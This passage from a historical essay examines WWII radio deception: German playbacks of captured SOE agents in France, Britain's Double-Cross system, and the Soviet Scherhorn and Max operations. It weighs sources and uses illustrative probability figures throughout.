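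A personal question is a weak test once the enemy has had weeks to talk to the agent, as some invented figures show. Suppose that London put the chance of capture at 80%, that a free agent would answer correctly 95% of the time, and that captors would do so only 10% of the time. Correct answers would then cut the chance of capture to about 30%. But the captors were holding the one person who knew the answers. If they could get the answers from her half the time, the chance of capture would fall only to 68%. London should also have taken the delay into account.

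In December the Joint Intelligence Committee, the British government's central intelligence body, looked into German penetration of SOE and found F Section satisfactory. The committee believed that the section checked its circuits often, but the Germans were running three of them at the time.

F Section cautiously began sending weapons again. Goetz asked for twelve containers and received one, which made him think London had seen through him. Then an aircraft dropped half a million francs, and he changed his mind.

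On the night of 7 February four agents parachuted to a reception arranged over Noor's radio. London soon received messages from the radio of one of them, Robert Byerly, but they contained none of the special phrases he had agreed orally before he left, so F Section had to presume that the Germans had captured him. Antelme still wanted to go, and three weeks later he jumped to the same false circuit with his operator, Lionel Lee, and a courier, Madeleine Damerment. He had asked for a reception because he no longer knew anyone in France he could trust. His orders were to leave the reception party as soon as possible, a precaution against careless members that could not protect him if the party was German.

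The Germans told London that Antelme had fractured his skull on landing, rather than try to imitate him. They sent medical bulletins for a month and then reported him dead. Lee had given the Germans false positions for his security checks, and they used those positions in his messages, but the British signals staff marked every message "special check present". The signallers found their mistake only when Morel, an F Section officer, disliked the tone of the messages and asked for a second look in mid-April.

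### The voice on the S-phone

The Germans deceived London for longer with Macalister's radio than with Norman's. Macalister had sent nothing before his capture, so F Section had no earlier messages to compare with the German ones. The Germans also had his correct security checks, presumably because he had written them down. Joseph Placke of the SD impersonated Pickersgill and toured eastern France to build up ARCHDEACON, the circuit that Pickersgill should have led. He recruited genuine French resisters to receive the drops, and they did not know that Germans in plain clothes drove the lorries that took the weapons away.

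Over ten months London sent this circuit 15 large deliveries. It also sent a sabotage instructor, who vanished, and six more agents in early March 1944. Two of those six had agreed spoken phrases with Morel, as Byerly had. When neither phrase came, Morel grew suspicious. He proposed that an officer fly over in May and talk to the circuit by S-phone, a device for speaking between the ground and an aircraft.

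The Germans brought Pickersgill back from a prison in the east to do the talking. He attacked his guards with a broken bottle, killed two of them and jumped from a window before a sentry shot him. Another captured organiser, John Starr, who had been helping the SD in return for comfortable quarters, refused at the last minute to take his place. A German spoke instead, but Morel, listening in the aircraft, recognised the accent, and the drops stopped.

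A fourth operator, Marcel Rousset, had tried to expose his own playback by telling the Germans to send his organiser's messages in English, when he had always sent them in French. London asked why the organiser had changed languages. The Germans ran that circuit for nine months.

F Section's second-in-command, Bourne-Paterson, later wrote that the section kept supplying circuits it knew to be in German hands to give new ones time to establish themselves. There is some support for this, since in April 1944 he and Morel proposed keeping up contact with Noor's old circuit for that reason, and Foot credits the tactic with drawing German attention away from new groups in Normandy. But they wrote that proposal after the 17 agents had jumped, and Foot says nobody on the British side meant to send them to their deaths.

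### Carelessness, Déricourt or a British plan?

People still disagree about why Suttill's circuit fell. Much of the suspicion falls on Henri Déricourt, a French pilot who organised F Section's secret landings in northern France. Coldspur's *The ‘Prosper’ Disaster*, a critique of the official account, describes how he let the Germans copy letters that agents were sending to England. Foot also concludes that he served both sides, and reports that SD officers called him perhaps their best agent. A French military court acquitted him in 1948, after Bodington testified that he had known of Déricourt's contacts with the Germans.

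It is less clear whether those letters led to the June arrests. Kieffer credited his first insight into F Section to Norman and to "documentary material", which could include the copied mail or papers found on prisoners. How far the arrests spread depended heavily on security. The communist groups attached to Prosper had kept their leaders' addresses and arms stores secret from Suttill, and the arrests did not reach them.

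A more serious accusation is that the British let the circuit fall on purpose. Robert Marshall argued in a 1988 book that Claude Dansey of MI6 had arranged its betrayal through Déricourt. The supposed motive was to support COCKADE, a 1943 deception plan that included STARKEY, a fake landing in northern France meant to keep German troops there. Captured agents who expected an invasion would have made the threat more believable. Suttill visited London that May and seems to have returned believing a landing was close.

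Coldspur finds a weak point in the official denial. Foot first wrote that nobody had used SOE's work in France for deception, and in a later edition added the words "STARKEY apart". But the earlier edition already contradicted his claim by describing false invasion warnings that the BBC broadcast to SOE's French circuits as part of a deception plan. Those warnings went out that autumn, though, months after the arrests, and exploiting the circuits' loose talk did not require anyone to betray them. Buckmaster gives conflicting accounts of what Suttill heard in May. In one memoir he wrote that London had recalled Suttill to help quell invasion rumours, and in another that Suttill had received word that D-Day might be close. Coldspur itself calls Buckmaster a devious and unreliable witness.

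The organiser's son, Francis J. Suttill, has reconstructed the arrests from newly released material, including SOE personnel files, French police reports and the papers of a post-war military court. He concludes that the circuit was not, and could not have been, betrayed for a deception plan, and that nobody in Britain contributed to the speed of its collapse. He has a personal stake in the question, although a British betrayal would arguably be kinder to his father's memory than bad security. His reconstruction is better evidence than a possible motive for betrayal because it traces the arrests themselves. "Could not have been" is still a strong claim, since the arrests can't show everything that people in London wanted.

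The critics have shown that Foot's denial was too sweeping and that Déricourt was dangerous. They still need evidence that someone in London decided to give Suttill up, which a contradictory memoir and an altered sentence do not provide. Such a decision also would not explain why F Section parachuted Antelme, one of its best men, into German hands in February 1944, five months after STARKEY ended.

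## Why did the Abwehr never discover that its agents in Britain were British-controlled?

While the Abwehr was deceiving SOE in the Netherlands, the British were deceiving the Abwehr on a larger scale. Masterman (1972) claimed in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* that Britain "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in the country for most of the war. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that approved the agents' messages, and wrote the book in 1945 as a secret report for MI5, the British security service.

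The claim covers only spies, and Germany could also learn about Britain from air reconnaissance, intercepted radio, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, and pre-war knowledge that it updated from newspapers. The claim is also limited to the four years between the fall of France and the Allied return in 1944, when almost the only legal routes into Britain were through Sweden and Portugal. *A Game of Human Chess* (Sharma, 2015) repeats an earlier historian's count that MI5 neutralised all but four of the Abwehr's agents.

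### From a prison cell to the Twenty Committee

MI5's first double agent of the war was an electrical engineer it called Snow, who had previously supplied information to both MI6 and the Abwehr. The police detained him when war broke out, and in September 1939 he radioed Hamburg from a cell in Wandsworth Prison, under British direction. His contacts led MI5 to three German agents, and the code the Germans had given him helped British codebreakers read other Abwehr messages.

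The Abwehr also relied on Snow for details of British identity papers, which MI5 supplied. In the autumn of 1940 it landed more than 25 agents in Britain, mostly by parachute or small boat, with papers forged from those details, which made them easier to catch. One of them, Summer, hurt himself on landing, and the Germans asked Snow by radio to find him somewhere to stay. MI5 already had Summer in custody. In exchange for a promise to spare the life of his friend Wulf Schmidt, Summer revealed that Schmidt would soon follow. Schmidt, whom MI5 called Tate, exchanged messages with Hamburg from October 1940 until 2 May 1945, a few hours before the city fell.

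MI5 could use a parachuted agent only if it caught him at once, if few people had seen the arrest, if he agreed to cooperate and if someone understood his code. It then gave him a case officer, who worked out what the agent would know, want and complain about. If the Germans asked about a factory, the agent or a substitute went to look at it, so the report described what a real spy would have seen.

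The Twenty Committee, which Masterman chaired, met weekly from January 1941 until May 1945. It was named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. Its members came from the armed services, MI5, MI6 and the home defence authorities. No message could go to the enemy without written approval. The members weighed what each piece of information would give away against what the agent might later achieve. They also compared the agents' reports to make sure that they did not contradict each other on important facts or look too much alike.

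Security checks were a danger here too. In early messages MI5 changed the wording and date format, in case the agent had hidden a warning in them. Sometimes it sent one message and then faked a breakdown to gain time for more questioning. According to the interrogation that Sharma cites, the safe-breaker Eddie Chapman, codenamed Zigzag, told MI5 that five Fs at the start of a message meant he was free. MI5 could then add the Fs itself, so they no longer showed that he was free. Another agent, Lily Sergueiev, kept her check secret from MI5 while transmitting in the spring of 1944, and could have warned the Germans at any time. A Belgian doctor may have warned them, since they never answered his letters.

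MI5 could often read what the Germans said to one another, whereas Giskes had to judge London's trust from its replies and parachute drops. British stations intercepted Abwehr radio traffic on the Continent, and Bletchley Park decrypted it. Masterman, who called this material "secret sources", wrote that it showed that agents' reports were forwarded to Berlin and believed there. But Hamburg sent Tate's reports to Berlin by landline, so the British could not intercept them by radio. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* recounts that the Twenty Committee wondered in December 1943 whether the Germans had seen through him, but the committee had no easy way to find out.

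### Snow's confession in Lisbon

Early in 1941 Snow flew to Lisbon to meet Major Ritter, the Hamburg officer who ran him. Celery, who was working for MI5, followed by sea. Snow had described him to the Germans as a new assistant.

When Snow came back, he said that he had confessed everything after Ritter accused him of working for the British. Celery insisted that Snow had never warned him. Celery had gone on to Germany, where he spent about three weeks and underwent a severe interrogation before coming home. The Germans had given Snow £10,000 and some fountain pens fitted with detonators.

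If Snow had really confessed, the Abwehr could no longer trust Summer, whom Snow's assistant had supposedly nursed, or Tate, who had received £100 through Snow. MI5 thought Snow had most likely invented the confrontation because his position had become too complicated for him. The money and Celery's safe return support this, although Snow never changed his story during a long imprisonment. MI5 told Hamburg that Snow was too ill to continue, and kept Tate transmitting.

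The Germans kept trying to fund Tate afterwards, which also suggests that Snow had not exposed him. In May 1941 they parachuted in another agent, Richter, with money for Tate. The British arrested Richter and executed him that December. If the Germans had suspected Tate and sent Richter as a test, Richter's disappearance would have confirmed their suspicion. Yet they next arranged for a Japanese naval attaché to hand Tate £200 in a newspaper on a London bus, and the police photographed the exchange.

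### Garbo's invented England

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 called Garbo, deceived the Germans for nine months before he came under British control. The British turned him down when he volunteered in January 1941, so he offered himself to the Germans in Madrid, hoping this would make him more useful to Britain. In July he set out for England with secret ink, money and a list of questions, but went no further than Lisbon.

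There he wrote long reports supposedly from England, using a guidebook, a map and an out-of-date railway timetable. When the timetable showed that a line was busy, he reported new pillboxes and barbed wire along it. He invented three subagents, and their expense accounts made little sense because he didn't understand British money. The Germans still trusted him, and when he reported a convoy leaving Liverpool for Malta, they made elaborate preparations to intercept it.

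The convoy did not exist, so this should have been a good test of Garbo. But a real convoy can change course or stay in port, and an agent in Liverpool might not know. Masterman thought the Germans believed Garbo because he told them what they expected to hear and many of his guesses were close to the truth.

In April 1942 the British smuggled Juan Pujol, the agent they called Garbo, to England. By the spring of 1944 he was supposedly running a network of fourteen active agents and eleven well-placed contacts, but he was the only agent who existed. His case officer could put a subagent wherever the deception needed one, and could also get rid of him. Before the Allied landings in North Africa, the subagent in Liverpool would have been able to see too much, so MI5 invented his illness and death. It placed an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the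 widow. The Germans couldn't verify the death from an obituary that MI5 had placed, just as London learned nothing about Kootwijk from the Dutch newspapers.

By August 1944 Garbo's organisation had sent about 400 secret letters and 2,000 long radio messages, and the Germans had paid it about £20,000. They had also given Garbo a cipher that their own stations were using.

### Five agents and one controller

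The Allies could not hide that they would land somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. They wanted the Germans to expect the main attack at the eastern end, in the Pas de Calais, and to go on expecting it after the landings in Normandy, so they created a threatening army group in south-east England, made up of real American troops and an invented British army. Garbo reported its units, and so did Brutus, a Polish officer. An invented railway clerk in Kent supplied Tate with the arrangements for moving it to the ports by train.

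Invented figures show how persuasive agreement among the agents should have been. If five agents are independent and each has a 20% chance of making the same error, there is about a 0.03% chance that all five make it. Suppose a German analyst starts with even odds that there is an army in Kent. Each agent reports an army 80% of the time if one is there and 20% of the time if not, so each report of an army multiplies the odds by four. Five independent reports multiply them by 1,024, so the analyst should be more than 99.9% sure.

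Now suppose the analyst allows a 10% chance that one controller directs all five agents and will have them report the army whether or not it exists. The chance of five matching reports is then about 39% if the army exists and 10% if it doesn't, so the reports multiply the odds that it exists by only about four. He should be 80% sure that the army exists, as he would be after one report from one independent agent. He should also raise his estimate that one controller directs all five agents from 10% to about 40%.

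Being able to check some of the agents' reports made the Germans trust them more. The agents had already identified the real divisions that arrived in Normandy, and German officers could confirm this from prisoners. This made them more willing to believe the same agents about the divisions supposedly still in England, many of which did not exist. On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo sent a summary claiming that the Allies had had 75 divisions in Britain on D-Day, when they had had about 50. He pointed out that no part of the army group in the south-east was fighting in Normandy, and concluded that a second attack was coming. Two days later Berlin told Madrid that his organisation's reports of the past week had been "confirmed without exception".

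Soon after his message, two armoured divisions moved towards the Pas de Calais, and an infantry division that had orders to leave the area turned back. About seven divisions that might have gone to Normandy stayed in the Pas de Calais area for a fortnight. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the agents. Masterman refused to divide the credit among the agents, the dummy landing craft and the false radio traffic, which all supported the same deception. He also cited newspaper reports that General Jodl, a senior German commander, gave the defence of the flying-bomb and rocket sites as another reason for keeping troops there.

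A coincidence later seemed to confirm Tate's false reports. Early in 1945 he reported minefields that did not exist, to frighten German submarines away from the western approaches to Britain. A submarine's crew then reported that a mine had damaged it so badly that they had to scuttle it. They gave only a vague position, but it roughly matched one of Tate's invented minefields, and the Germans closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their submarines.

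### What the Abwehr could have compared

The simplest explanation for the Abwehr's failure is that it had no free agent in Britain to contradict the controlled ones. MI5 did not dare to believe this at first, and its officers kept the agents' lies small because they assumed that undiscovered spies were checking them. They knew of one man, Ter Braak, who had probably landed by parachute and escaped capture. He took lodgings in Cambridge in November 1940, apparently never reached Germany by radio, and killed himself in a half-built air-raid shelter after his money ran out.

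But the Abwehr had sources outside MI5's control. The reports credited to Josefine came from the Swedish naval attaché in London and his associates, and reached the Abwehr through Stockholm. Ostro, a fabricator in the Iberian peninsula, invented agents in England, and MI5 feared he might name the right landing beaches by luck. A diplomat in London would have had difficulty showing that an army in Kent did not exist, and Ostro could not have shown it because he had no real agents there.

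The Abwehr also reduced its own chances of having an independent agent in Britain. It told newcomers to go to established agents for money or help, and MI5 controlled those agents. Before Dusko Popov, a Yugoslav whom MI5 called Tricycle, left for England, the Germans gave him the name of their best and most secret agent there, a Czech who was already working for MI5. A newcomer who followed such instructions revealed himself to MI5, and the Abwehr then had to ask other controlled agents what had become of him.

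The Germans could have used air reconnaissance to check their agents' claims about factories, airfields and shipping. Coldspur notes that by 1944 they could not fly proper reconnaissance across the Channel. This helps explain why the invasion deception succeeded, although the dummy landing craft were put out for German pilots to see. It doesn't explain why Snow and Tate went undetected in 1940 and 1941, when German aircraft were constantly over England.

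The Germans could tell how long Garbo spent on the air without an aircraft or another agent to check. His message of 9 June took two hours, whereas SOE told its operators in Europe to keep transmissions under five minutes. Several historians think this should have exposed him, but David Kahn, whom Coldspur quotes, argues that the risk made the message seem more important. A genuine agent might have survived transmitting for that long. Guy Liddell, MI5's head of counter-espionage, recorded a test in spring 1944 in which Garbo's radio was on the air for a total of 29 hours over a month before the detection vans began looking. They started in the wrong place, and bearings from fixed stations could be 50 to 60 miles out. The Germans had also told Garbo to imitate British Army radio procedure, so they had a reason to think he could hide. But they didn't know how poor British detection was, and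 they used detection vans themselves, so they should at least have asked him how he was avoiding detection.

### Officers who needed their agents

Some Germans came to the right conclusion. Coldspur reports that Berlin believed the British controlled every parachutist in Tate's group. Major Boeckel, who had trained the group in Hamburg, kept in touch with Tate anyway. He did so "despite warnings", according to the record of his post-war interrogation.

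The Abwehr gave its officers good reasons not to question their own agents. Any officer could recruit and run an agent, and his reputation and probably his income depended on how well his agents did. Their reports reached Berlin through him, and he often passed them on without examining them closely and defended his agents if anyone doubted them. The Abwehr could be wary of people it had not found itself. MI5 sent likely recruits abroad as dangles, hoping the Abwehr would take them on, but it rarely did.

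MI5 unintentionally tested the Abwehr's trust in its agents. It ran a Belgian seaman, Scruffy, as badly as it could, so that the Germans would realise he was under British control and conclude that the British were poor at running double agents. The plan failed because the Germans went on believing in him. MI5's case officers may therefore have needed less skill than they thought, at least with an agent the Abwehr had already accepted.

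The agents often kept the Germans' trust even when their reports proved wrong. MI5 expected to lose those who reported preparations to invade Norway, but usually did not. The Germans could suppose that the Allies had changed their minds, or that an honest agent had fallen for a British trick. In May 1944 the agent Bronx warned them by coded telegram that the Allies would land in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. No landing followed, yet in March 1945 the Germans asked her to use a similar code to warn of the next invasion. Such mistakes did little to expose a controlled agent because an honest one could easily have made them too.

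British case officers grew attached to their agents too, but the heads of their section made the final decisions, and the Twenty Committee saw all the traffic together. Different Abwehr stations often didn't know what the others were doing, so nobody routinely compared their agents. This difference in organisation is easier to defend as an explanation than the "personal integrity" of everyone involved on the British side, which Masterman preferred to stress. His claim can't be right as it stands, because Anthony Blunt, one of Liddell's officers, was spying for the Soviet Union.

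In February 1944 Hitler's regime removed Admiral Canaris, the head of the Abwehr, and began to absorb his organisation into the rival SS security apparatus. Rivalry between the services might have led the new chiefs to scrutinise the Abwehr's agents, but they had never worked with them and were under great pressure, with little time to review old cases. Masterman thought that an earlier change might have destroyed much of the British double-agent system.

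The Germans came closest to discovering that the British controlled their agents when they arrested one of their own officers, Johann Jebsen, who had brought his friend Popov into the Abwehr. In 1943 Popov told MI5 he was certain that Jebsen knew he was working for the British, and by the end of September Jebsen had agreed to help them too. Jebsen then told the British enough about Garbo for them to arrest him. If they did not, Jebsen could work out that Garbo was already working for them. The following February, Garbo's case officer advised against using Garbo for the invasion deception, in case Jebsen gave him away.

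In the spring of 1944 the Germans tricked Jebsen into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany. MI5 closed down Popov's network but kept Garbo going. Masterman, writing in 1945, supposed that the invasion had come before the Germans could make sense of the case. Coldspur reports the later finding that they tortured and killed Jebsen and that he told them nothing. Either way, his arrest gave the Germans a chance to discover that their agents were British-controlled a few weeks before D-Day.

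### Did the Abwehr know?

John Bryden, a Canadian writer, claims in *Fighting to Lose* that the Abwehr knew the British controlled its agents and played along, because Canaris was secretly helping the Allies. Some evidence fits this claim. Officers in Berlin had doubts about the parachutists, and Colonel Reile in Paris suspected that Brutus had changed sides. Canaris reportedly told Jebsen he didn't care if the British controlled every German agent in Britain, as long as he could tell the High Command he had agents reporting regularly. According to Coldspur, officers who pursued their doubts were posted to the Russian front.

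Bryden is also right that readers should be careful with Masterman's book, which, he complains, "came to be swallowed whole". Masterman had helped run the system and wanted the book published partly to restore public confidence in the secret services. Norman Holmes Pearson, an American who had worked on some of the cases, wrote in his foreword that the captured German records gave no reason to doubt the British account. But he treated German accounts that differed from it as proof that the deception had worked. That reasoning is circular, because no German evidence could count against the claim.

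Canaris's remark reached the British through Jebsen, and even if accurate, it shows that he was indifferent, not that he knew. The Germans' actions are better evidence. If the Abwehr as a whole had known, it would have had no reason to send Richter to Tate or to give Garbo a cipher its own stations were using. Canaris had also lost his post before the Normandy deception reached its height, and the men who replaced him kept acting on the agents' reports. Individual officers suspected the truth, and at least one knew part of it, but that does not amount to a service-wide plan.

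Tate's handlers in Hamburg seem to have believed in him to the end. He had left a suitcase of private papers and valuables there before his mission, and had recently asked about it. In their last message, on 2 May 1945, they told him that they had destroyed any documents that might be dangerous and delivered the suitcase to his sister.

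## How did Soviet radio games hold German belief until 1945?

German intelligence trusted Soviet-controlled agents on the eastern front, just as it trusted British-controlled ones in Britain. From the spring of 1942, a man in Moscow sent the Abwehr military information that the NKVD, the Soviet security ministry, had prepared. In August 1944 he reported that a large German unit was hiding in forests far behind Soviet lines. The unit did not exist, but the Germans supplied it by air that autumn and winter and were still in radio contact with it in the last days of the war.

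### Demyanov crosses the lines

*Operation Scherhorn*, an online history that compares German and Soviet versions of the affair, identifies the man as Alexander Demyanov. He was an NKVD operative who posed as a discontented bohemian and made contact with German intelligence in Moscow in 1941. The NKVD called the operation Monastyr ("monastery") and, to give Demyanov a cause to represent, invented Prestol ("throne"), an underground group of monarchists who supposedly wanted Germany to win.

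In December 1941 Demyanov presented himself at the Abwehr's office in Smolensk as a defector. He was a dangle, but he had crossed the front line to volunteer. The Abwehr trained him and sent him back to Moscow three months later. It then directed other agents to his flat, and the NKVD caught scores of them there.

In mid-1942 Demyanov's control officer, Willie Fischer, began using him for deception on a larger scale. For more than two years he sent scripted "military plans" to Reinhard Gehlen, head of Foreign Armies East, the German army's intelligence section for the Soviet Union. The NKVD mixed in true information to keep Gehlen's trust.

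### Did Moscow give away Operation Mars?

In November 1942 the Red Army launched two offensives. Operation Uranus surrounded the German 6th Army at Stalingrad. Operation Mars, around Rzhev, west of Moscow, was a costly failure. Pavel Sudoplatov, the NKVD officer who oversaw Monastyr, claimed in memoirs published in the 1990s that Demyanov had given Gehlen correct information about Mars. According to Sudoplatov, Moscow wanted to draw German attention away from Stalingrad, and the warning helped the Germans defeat the attack at Rzhev.

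The historian David Glantz argues that the Red Army never intended Mars as a diversion. He thinks that explanation came later and shielded Marshal Zhukov from blame for the defeat. If Stalin wanted Mars to succeed, he had little reason to betray it, which makes Sudoplatov's story much less likely, though Demyanov may still have sent a warning. The message itself, or a German record of it from before the attack, would be far better evidence than the memoir of Sudoplatov, who ran the case.

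The surprise at Stalingrad can also be explained without Demyanov's help. *Soviet Operational Deception* (Armstrong, 1989) quotes a Red Army study of how the 5th Tank Army prepared for the offensive. Its troops gathered 30 to 60 km behind the front, moved only at night and kept off the radio. One tank corps did not tell all its men their task until the evening before the attack. German pilots saw new units near the river Don and bombed the crossings from 10 November, but German commanders did not learn how large the force was. The study may have been written without knowledge of a secret NKVD agent, but the measures it describes could have been enough without one.

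If Sudoplatov was right, Gehlen had an excellent reason to trust Demyanov, because few analysts would expect an enemy to give away its own offensive. Begoum, however, later thought the Soviets capable of that kind of sacrifice.

### A regiment that had once existed

Sudoplatov wrote that Stalin, dissatisfied with the limited scope of Monastyr, ordered a new operation shortly before the Red Army's summer offensive of 1944, which destroyed Germany's Army Group Centre in Belorussia. The NKVD was to lure German commandos and intelligence officers into captivity by setting up a false German camp behind the Soviet advance and having it call for help. The operation was named Berezino after the area where the camp's soldiers were supposedly trapped.

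The Soviet deception began with real events. According to Ridley's *The Secret War Between Hitler and Stalin*, the Red Army had surrounded about 1,800 Germans near the Berezina river. The German command knew of the group and had some evidence that it was holding out, but did not know that only 200 of the men had survived and that all of them were prisoners. One was Lieutenant Colonel Heinrich Scherhorn, captured on 9 July.

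On 18 August Demyanov radioed that he had spoken to a captured soldier from the group. He said the group wanted to break out to the west but had many wounded and was short of food and ammunition. Berlin replied a week later and asked him to contact the unit. It offered supplies and a radio operator and asked exactly where to drop them, which let the NKVD choose where the Germans would land.

Scherhorn agreed to cooperate, and Gustav Rebele, a German communist posing as his aide, watched him day and night. The Soviets committed 32 intelligence officers and more than 250 servicemen to the operation, according to Zimmer, a journalist who draws on work by Robert Stephan, a former CIA counterintelligence specialist. The Soviets used prisoners of war to make a convincing camp of tents and dugouts.

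The imaginary force grew to about 2,500 men, including 884 wounded, who needed more medicine and supplies. It also gained 16 officers, all already Soviet prisoners. When the Germans asked detailed questions about an officer, the Soviets took him aside and asked him. London's questions about Noor Inayat Khan's family had failed to reveal her capture for the same reason.

Weapons and Warfare's *Heinrich Gerhard Scherhorn* describes one message that boasted of a successful attack on a Soviet supply column and others that asked the Germans to cancel airdrops because enemy troops were approaching. The cancellations should not have reassured the Germans, since the NKVD lost very little by postponing a delivery, but an officer might reason that a fraud would never refuse supplies.

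### The inspectors who reported from inside

Otto Skorzeny, the SS officer known for his commando operations, took charge of the rescue. He prepared four teams, each of five men by Ridley's count, and disguised them as Red Army soldiers, with shaved heads and coarse Russian cigarettes. If they found Scherhorn, they could confirm by radio that he existed.

Skorzeny later described what happened to the four teams. One disappeared before anyone could confirm that it had landed, and another vanished. A third was silent for four days, then reported that it had reached the camp, and Scherhorn himself spoke to the German command by radio. The fourth landed far from its target, set out on foot and lost contact, then crossed the front line in Lithuania three weeks later. This was the only team to return, and it had never seen the camp, so the only team that vouched for the camp was the one reporting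 from inside it.

Karl Kleinjung, another German communist who took part, recalled that the camp's first visitors, two SS commandos, arrived in September. Men in battered German uniforms, some of whom could not speak German, welcomed them and led them to Scherhorn's tent. After the meeting, the NKVD arrested the two and forced them to report a safe landing. In Zimmer's account, new arrivals met Scherhorn and radioed that all was well before the Soviets captured them. If that happened, a duress signal could not have helped, because the sender was still free and believed his own report.

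The signals failed with captured men too. Two parachutists who landed on 27 October radioed in under Soviet control, and Ridley writes that their message contained both the password and the secret codeword meant to show that the sender was free. The NKVD must have got the codeword from them or found it some other way.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Skorzeny thinks the camp is equally likely to be real or false. A team sent to a real camp gets through and reports favourably 60% of the time. A team sent to a false camp is captured, and its captors send an equally good report 50% of the time. A favourable report then raises the chance that the camp is real from 50% to only about 55%. If the inspectors had a signal that captors could obtain or imitate only 5% of the time, the same report would raise it to about 92%. Nearly all the value of the inspection therefore depends on the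 captors lacking the signal, which the Soviets had.

Ridley writes that Skorzeny also sent eight agents with no connection to the original teams to check whether Scherhorn's group existed. The Soviets captured all eight and used them in the deception. Keeping them separate would have protected them if someone in the original teams had talked, but they still had to look for the camp in territory the NKVD controlled and report by radio if they found it.

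A man who came out of the camp and spoke to German officers in person would have been a much better test. The Germans nearly arranged one when they proposed to fly out the wounded. Kleinjung thought this would have exposed the fraud. When two transport aircraft arrived over the airstrip one night, the NKVD staged a battle below them. One pilot tried to land anyway, and the Soviets switched off the runway lights just before he touched down. Skorzeny was then told that a Soviet air raid had put the runway permanently out of use.

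Zimmer describes another aircraft that did land. An intelligence officer, Oberleutnant Barfeldt, jumped out to meet Scherhorn while the plane was still taxiing, and a propeller killed him. The crew recovered his body and flew off. In nine months, the Germans seem to have got nothing back from the camp except that crew and radio messages. Supplies and men kept going in, and each attempt to bring someone out failed for a different, believable reason. London had seen the same pattern when it ordered Jambroes home from the Netherlands and heard that he had died in a gunfight.

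### Doubts at German headquarters

Some German officers suspected a radio playback, although the accounts disagree about who they were. *Operation Scherhorn*, relying on a 1971 history in *Der Spiegel* for this point, reports that Colonel Hans-Heinrich Worgitzky suspected a playback and refused to risk his men, but Gehlen overruled him. Ridley writes that Worgitzky decided, after much deliberation, that the information was probably reliable. Worgitzky may have held both views at different times. German officers may also have remembered their doubts more clearly after the war, once the deception was known.

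Ridley adds that Army Group Centre was never entirely convinced but felt unable to abandon soldiers who might be real. That was a defensible reason to drop food, since an officer who is 80% sure that a camp is a fraud may still risk some cargo for the remaining chance of helping 2,500 men. It was a much weaker reason to send radio operators and commandos, because if the camp was a fraud, the Germans would be delivering them to the enemy. The Germans do not seem to have treated the two decisions differently.

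When Gehlen took over the operation from Skorzeny on 20 February 1945, he declared that it had also become a matter of prestige and that the army must see it through by every means. By then the front had moved so far west that the Luftwaffe could not spare the fuel to reach Scherhorn, whose radio kept sending the Germans pleas for help. In March Skorzeny objected to Gehlen running the operation alone, and Gehlen reluctantly gave way. On 23 March the Germans promoted Scherhorn to colonel and awarded him the Knight's Cross.

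### What it cost the Germans

Zimmer reports Stephan's totals as 39 flights, 25 captured agents and intelligence officers, 13 radio sets, 225 packs of cargo and more than two million roubles. Russia's foreign intelligence service gives the same number of flights and radios but only 22 men. Ridley also gives 22 men, and puts the money at 2,258,330 roubles. The count of 25 may include officers whom the count of 22 leaves out. These counts are not independent, since Weapons and Warfare traces the figures of 25 men and 225 packs to an evaluation by Soviet state security, which had an interest in reporting success.

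The date of the last contact is also uncertain. Ridley quotes a farewell message of 1 May 1945 in which Berlin regretted that it could no longer send help or maintain radio contact. The Russian service dates the end to 5 May, while Kleinjung and Skorzeny both put it at 8 May, the day of the German surrender.

### The other Max

The Germans' codename for Demyanov was Max, which has caused a lot of confusion because "Max" was also the label for a much larger stream of reports on Soviet forces. Those came from Richard Kauder, alias Klatt, a Viennese of Jewish descent who ran an office for the Abwehr in Sofia. *Richard Kauder*, an online biography, counts about 10,700 Max cables between 1942 and 1944. A second series, "Moritz", covered the Mediterranean. Gehlen used the Sofia reports heavily too, and built much of his reputation on them.

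The biography cites Sudoplatov's praise of Max as a committed Soviet operative, but Sudoplatov's Max was Demyanov, so the praise is not evidence of who supplied Klatt. In some accounts, Klatt's cables also warned of Operation Mars. If they did, Sudoplatov may have credited Demyanov with a warning that Klatt sent from Sofia.

Kauder's American interrogator, Silver (1993), called the network a Soviet deception "from beginning to end" in *Questions, Questions, Questions*. Kauder claimed that Anton Turkul, an exiled White Russian general, had recruited sources in the Soviet Union, and that another émigré, Ira Longin, passed on their reports from Istanbul. When Silver pressed Longin on how he had sent the reports to Sofia, Longin gave several explanations before finally saying he had sent them by telephone. Silver also had microphones hidden in Kauder's house and questioned Colonel Wagner, the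 former head of the Abwehr office in Sofia.

Early in 1947 Silver and a British officer moved Kauder to a cell, where he tried to hang himself. Afterwards he admitted that he had suspected Soviet control since 1941. He also said that his main source, Joseph Schultz, had confessed near the end of the war that he had been a Soviet agent since 1939.

This admission is weaker evidence than Silver's certainty suggests. Kauder made it just after a suicide attempt, and the most important part was only what he said Schultz had told him. In its favor, the admission hurt his chances of getting the job he hoped for with American intelligence. Silver was also writing more than forty years later, and at least one of his memories is questionable. He recalled a CIA officer telling him in 1964 about a first meeting with Kauder in Salzburg, but according to the biography, Kauder died there in 1960.

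British investigators also decided that the Soviets had been involved, but through different people. *Richard KAUDER, alias Klatt*, the National Archives' catalogue entry for MI5's file, records their conclusion that Longin, and possibly Turkul, had been under Soviet control all along. According to Kauder, Schultz had described those two as figureheads who knew nothing of the Soviet involvement.

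The reports may also have been invented. The historian Winfried Meyer found that only about 10% of the bureau's Mediterranean reports matched real events. That counts against Moritz more than Max, but in April 1944 the heads of Soviet state security sent Stalin an analysis of intercepted German traffic from Sofia, and it found mainly false reports about the Red Army. Either a deceiver or a fabricator would send false reports. It is harder to explain why the security chiefs would intercept and assess the traffic for Stalin if their own people were writing it, although another Soviet service could have been running Klatt without their knowledge. The volume also fits invention better, because a deception staff would have had to keep about ten Max cables a day consistent with one another for three years.

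Neither side has proved its case, but Wagner did not need to settle the question. He told Berlin during the war that Kauder was either a complete fabricator or a channel for Soviet deception, and both were good reasons to stop relying on him. Wagner had noticed the map of the Soviet Union on Kauder's office wall, with a small light by each major city. Whenever an Abwehr officer visited, a light would flash and Kauder would announce that a report had just come in from Kiev, for example. Berlin replied that the reports had exceptional military value and ordered Wagner not to interfere.

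## How did Polish state security get the West to finance a false resistance?

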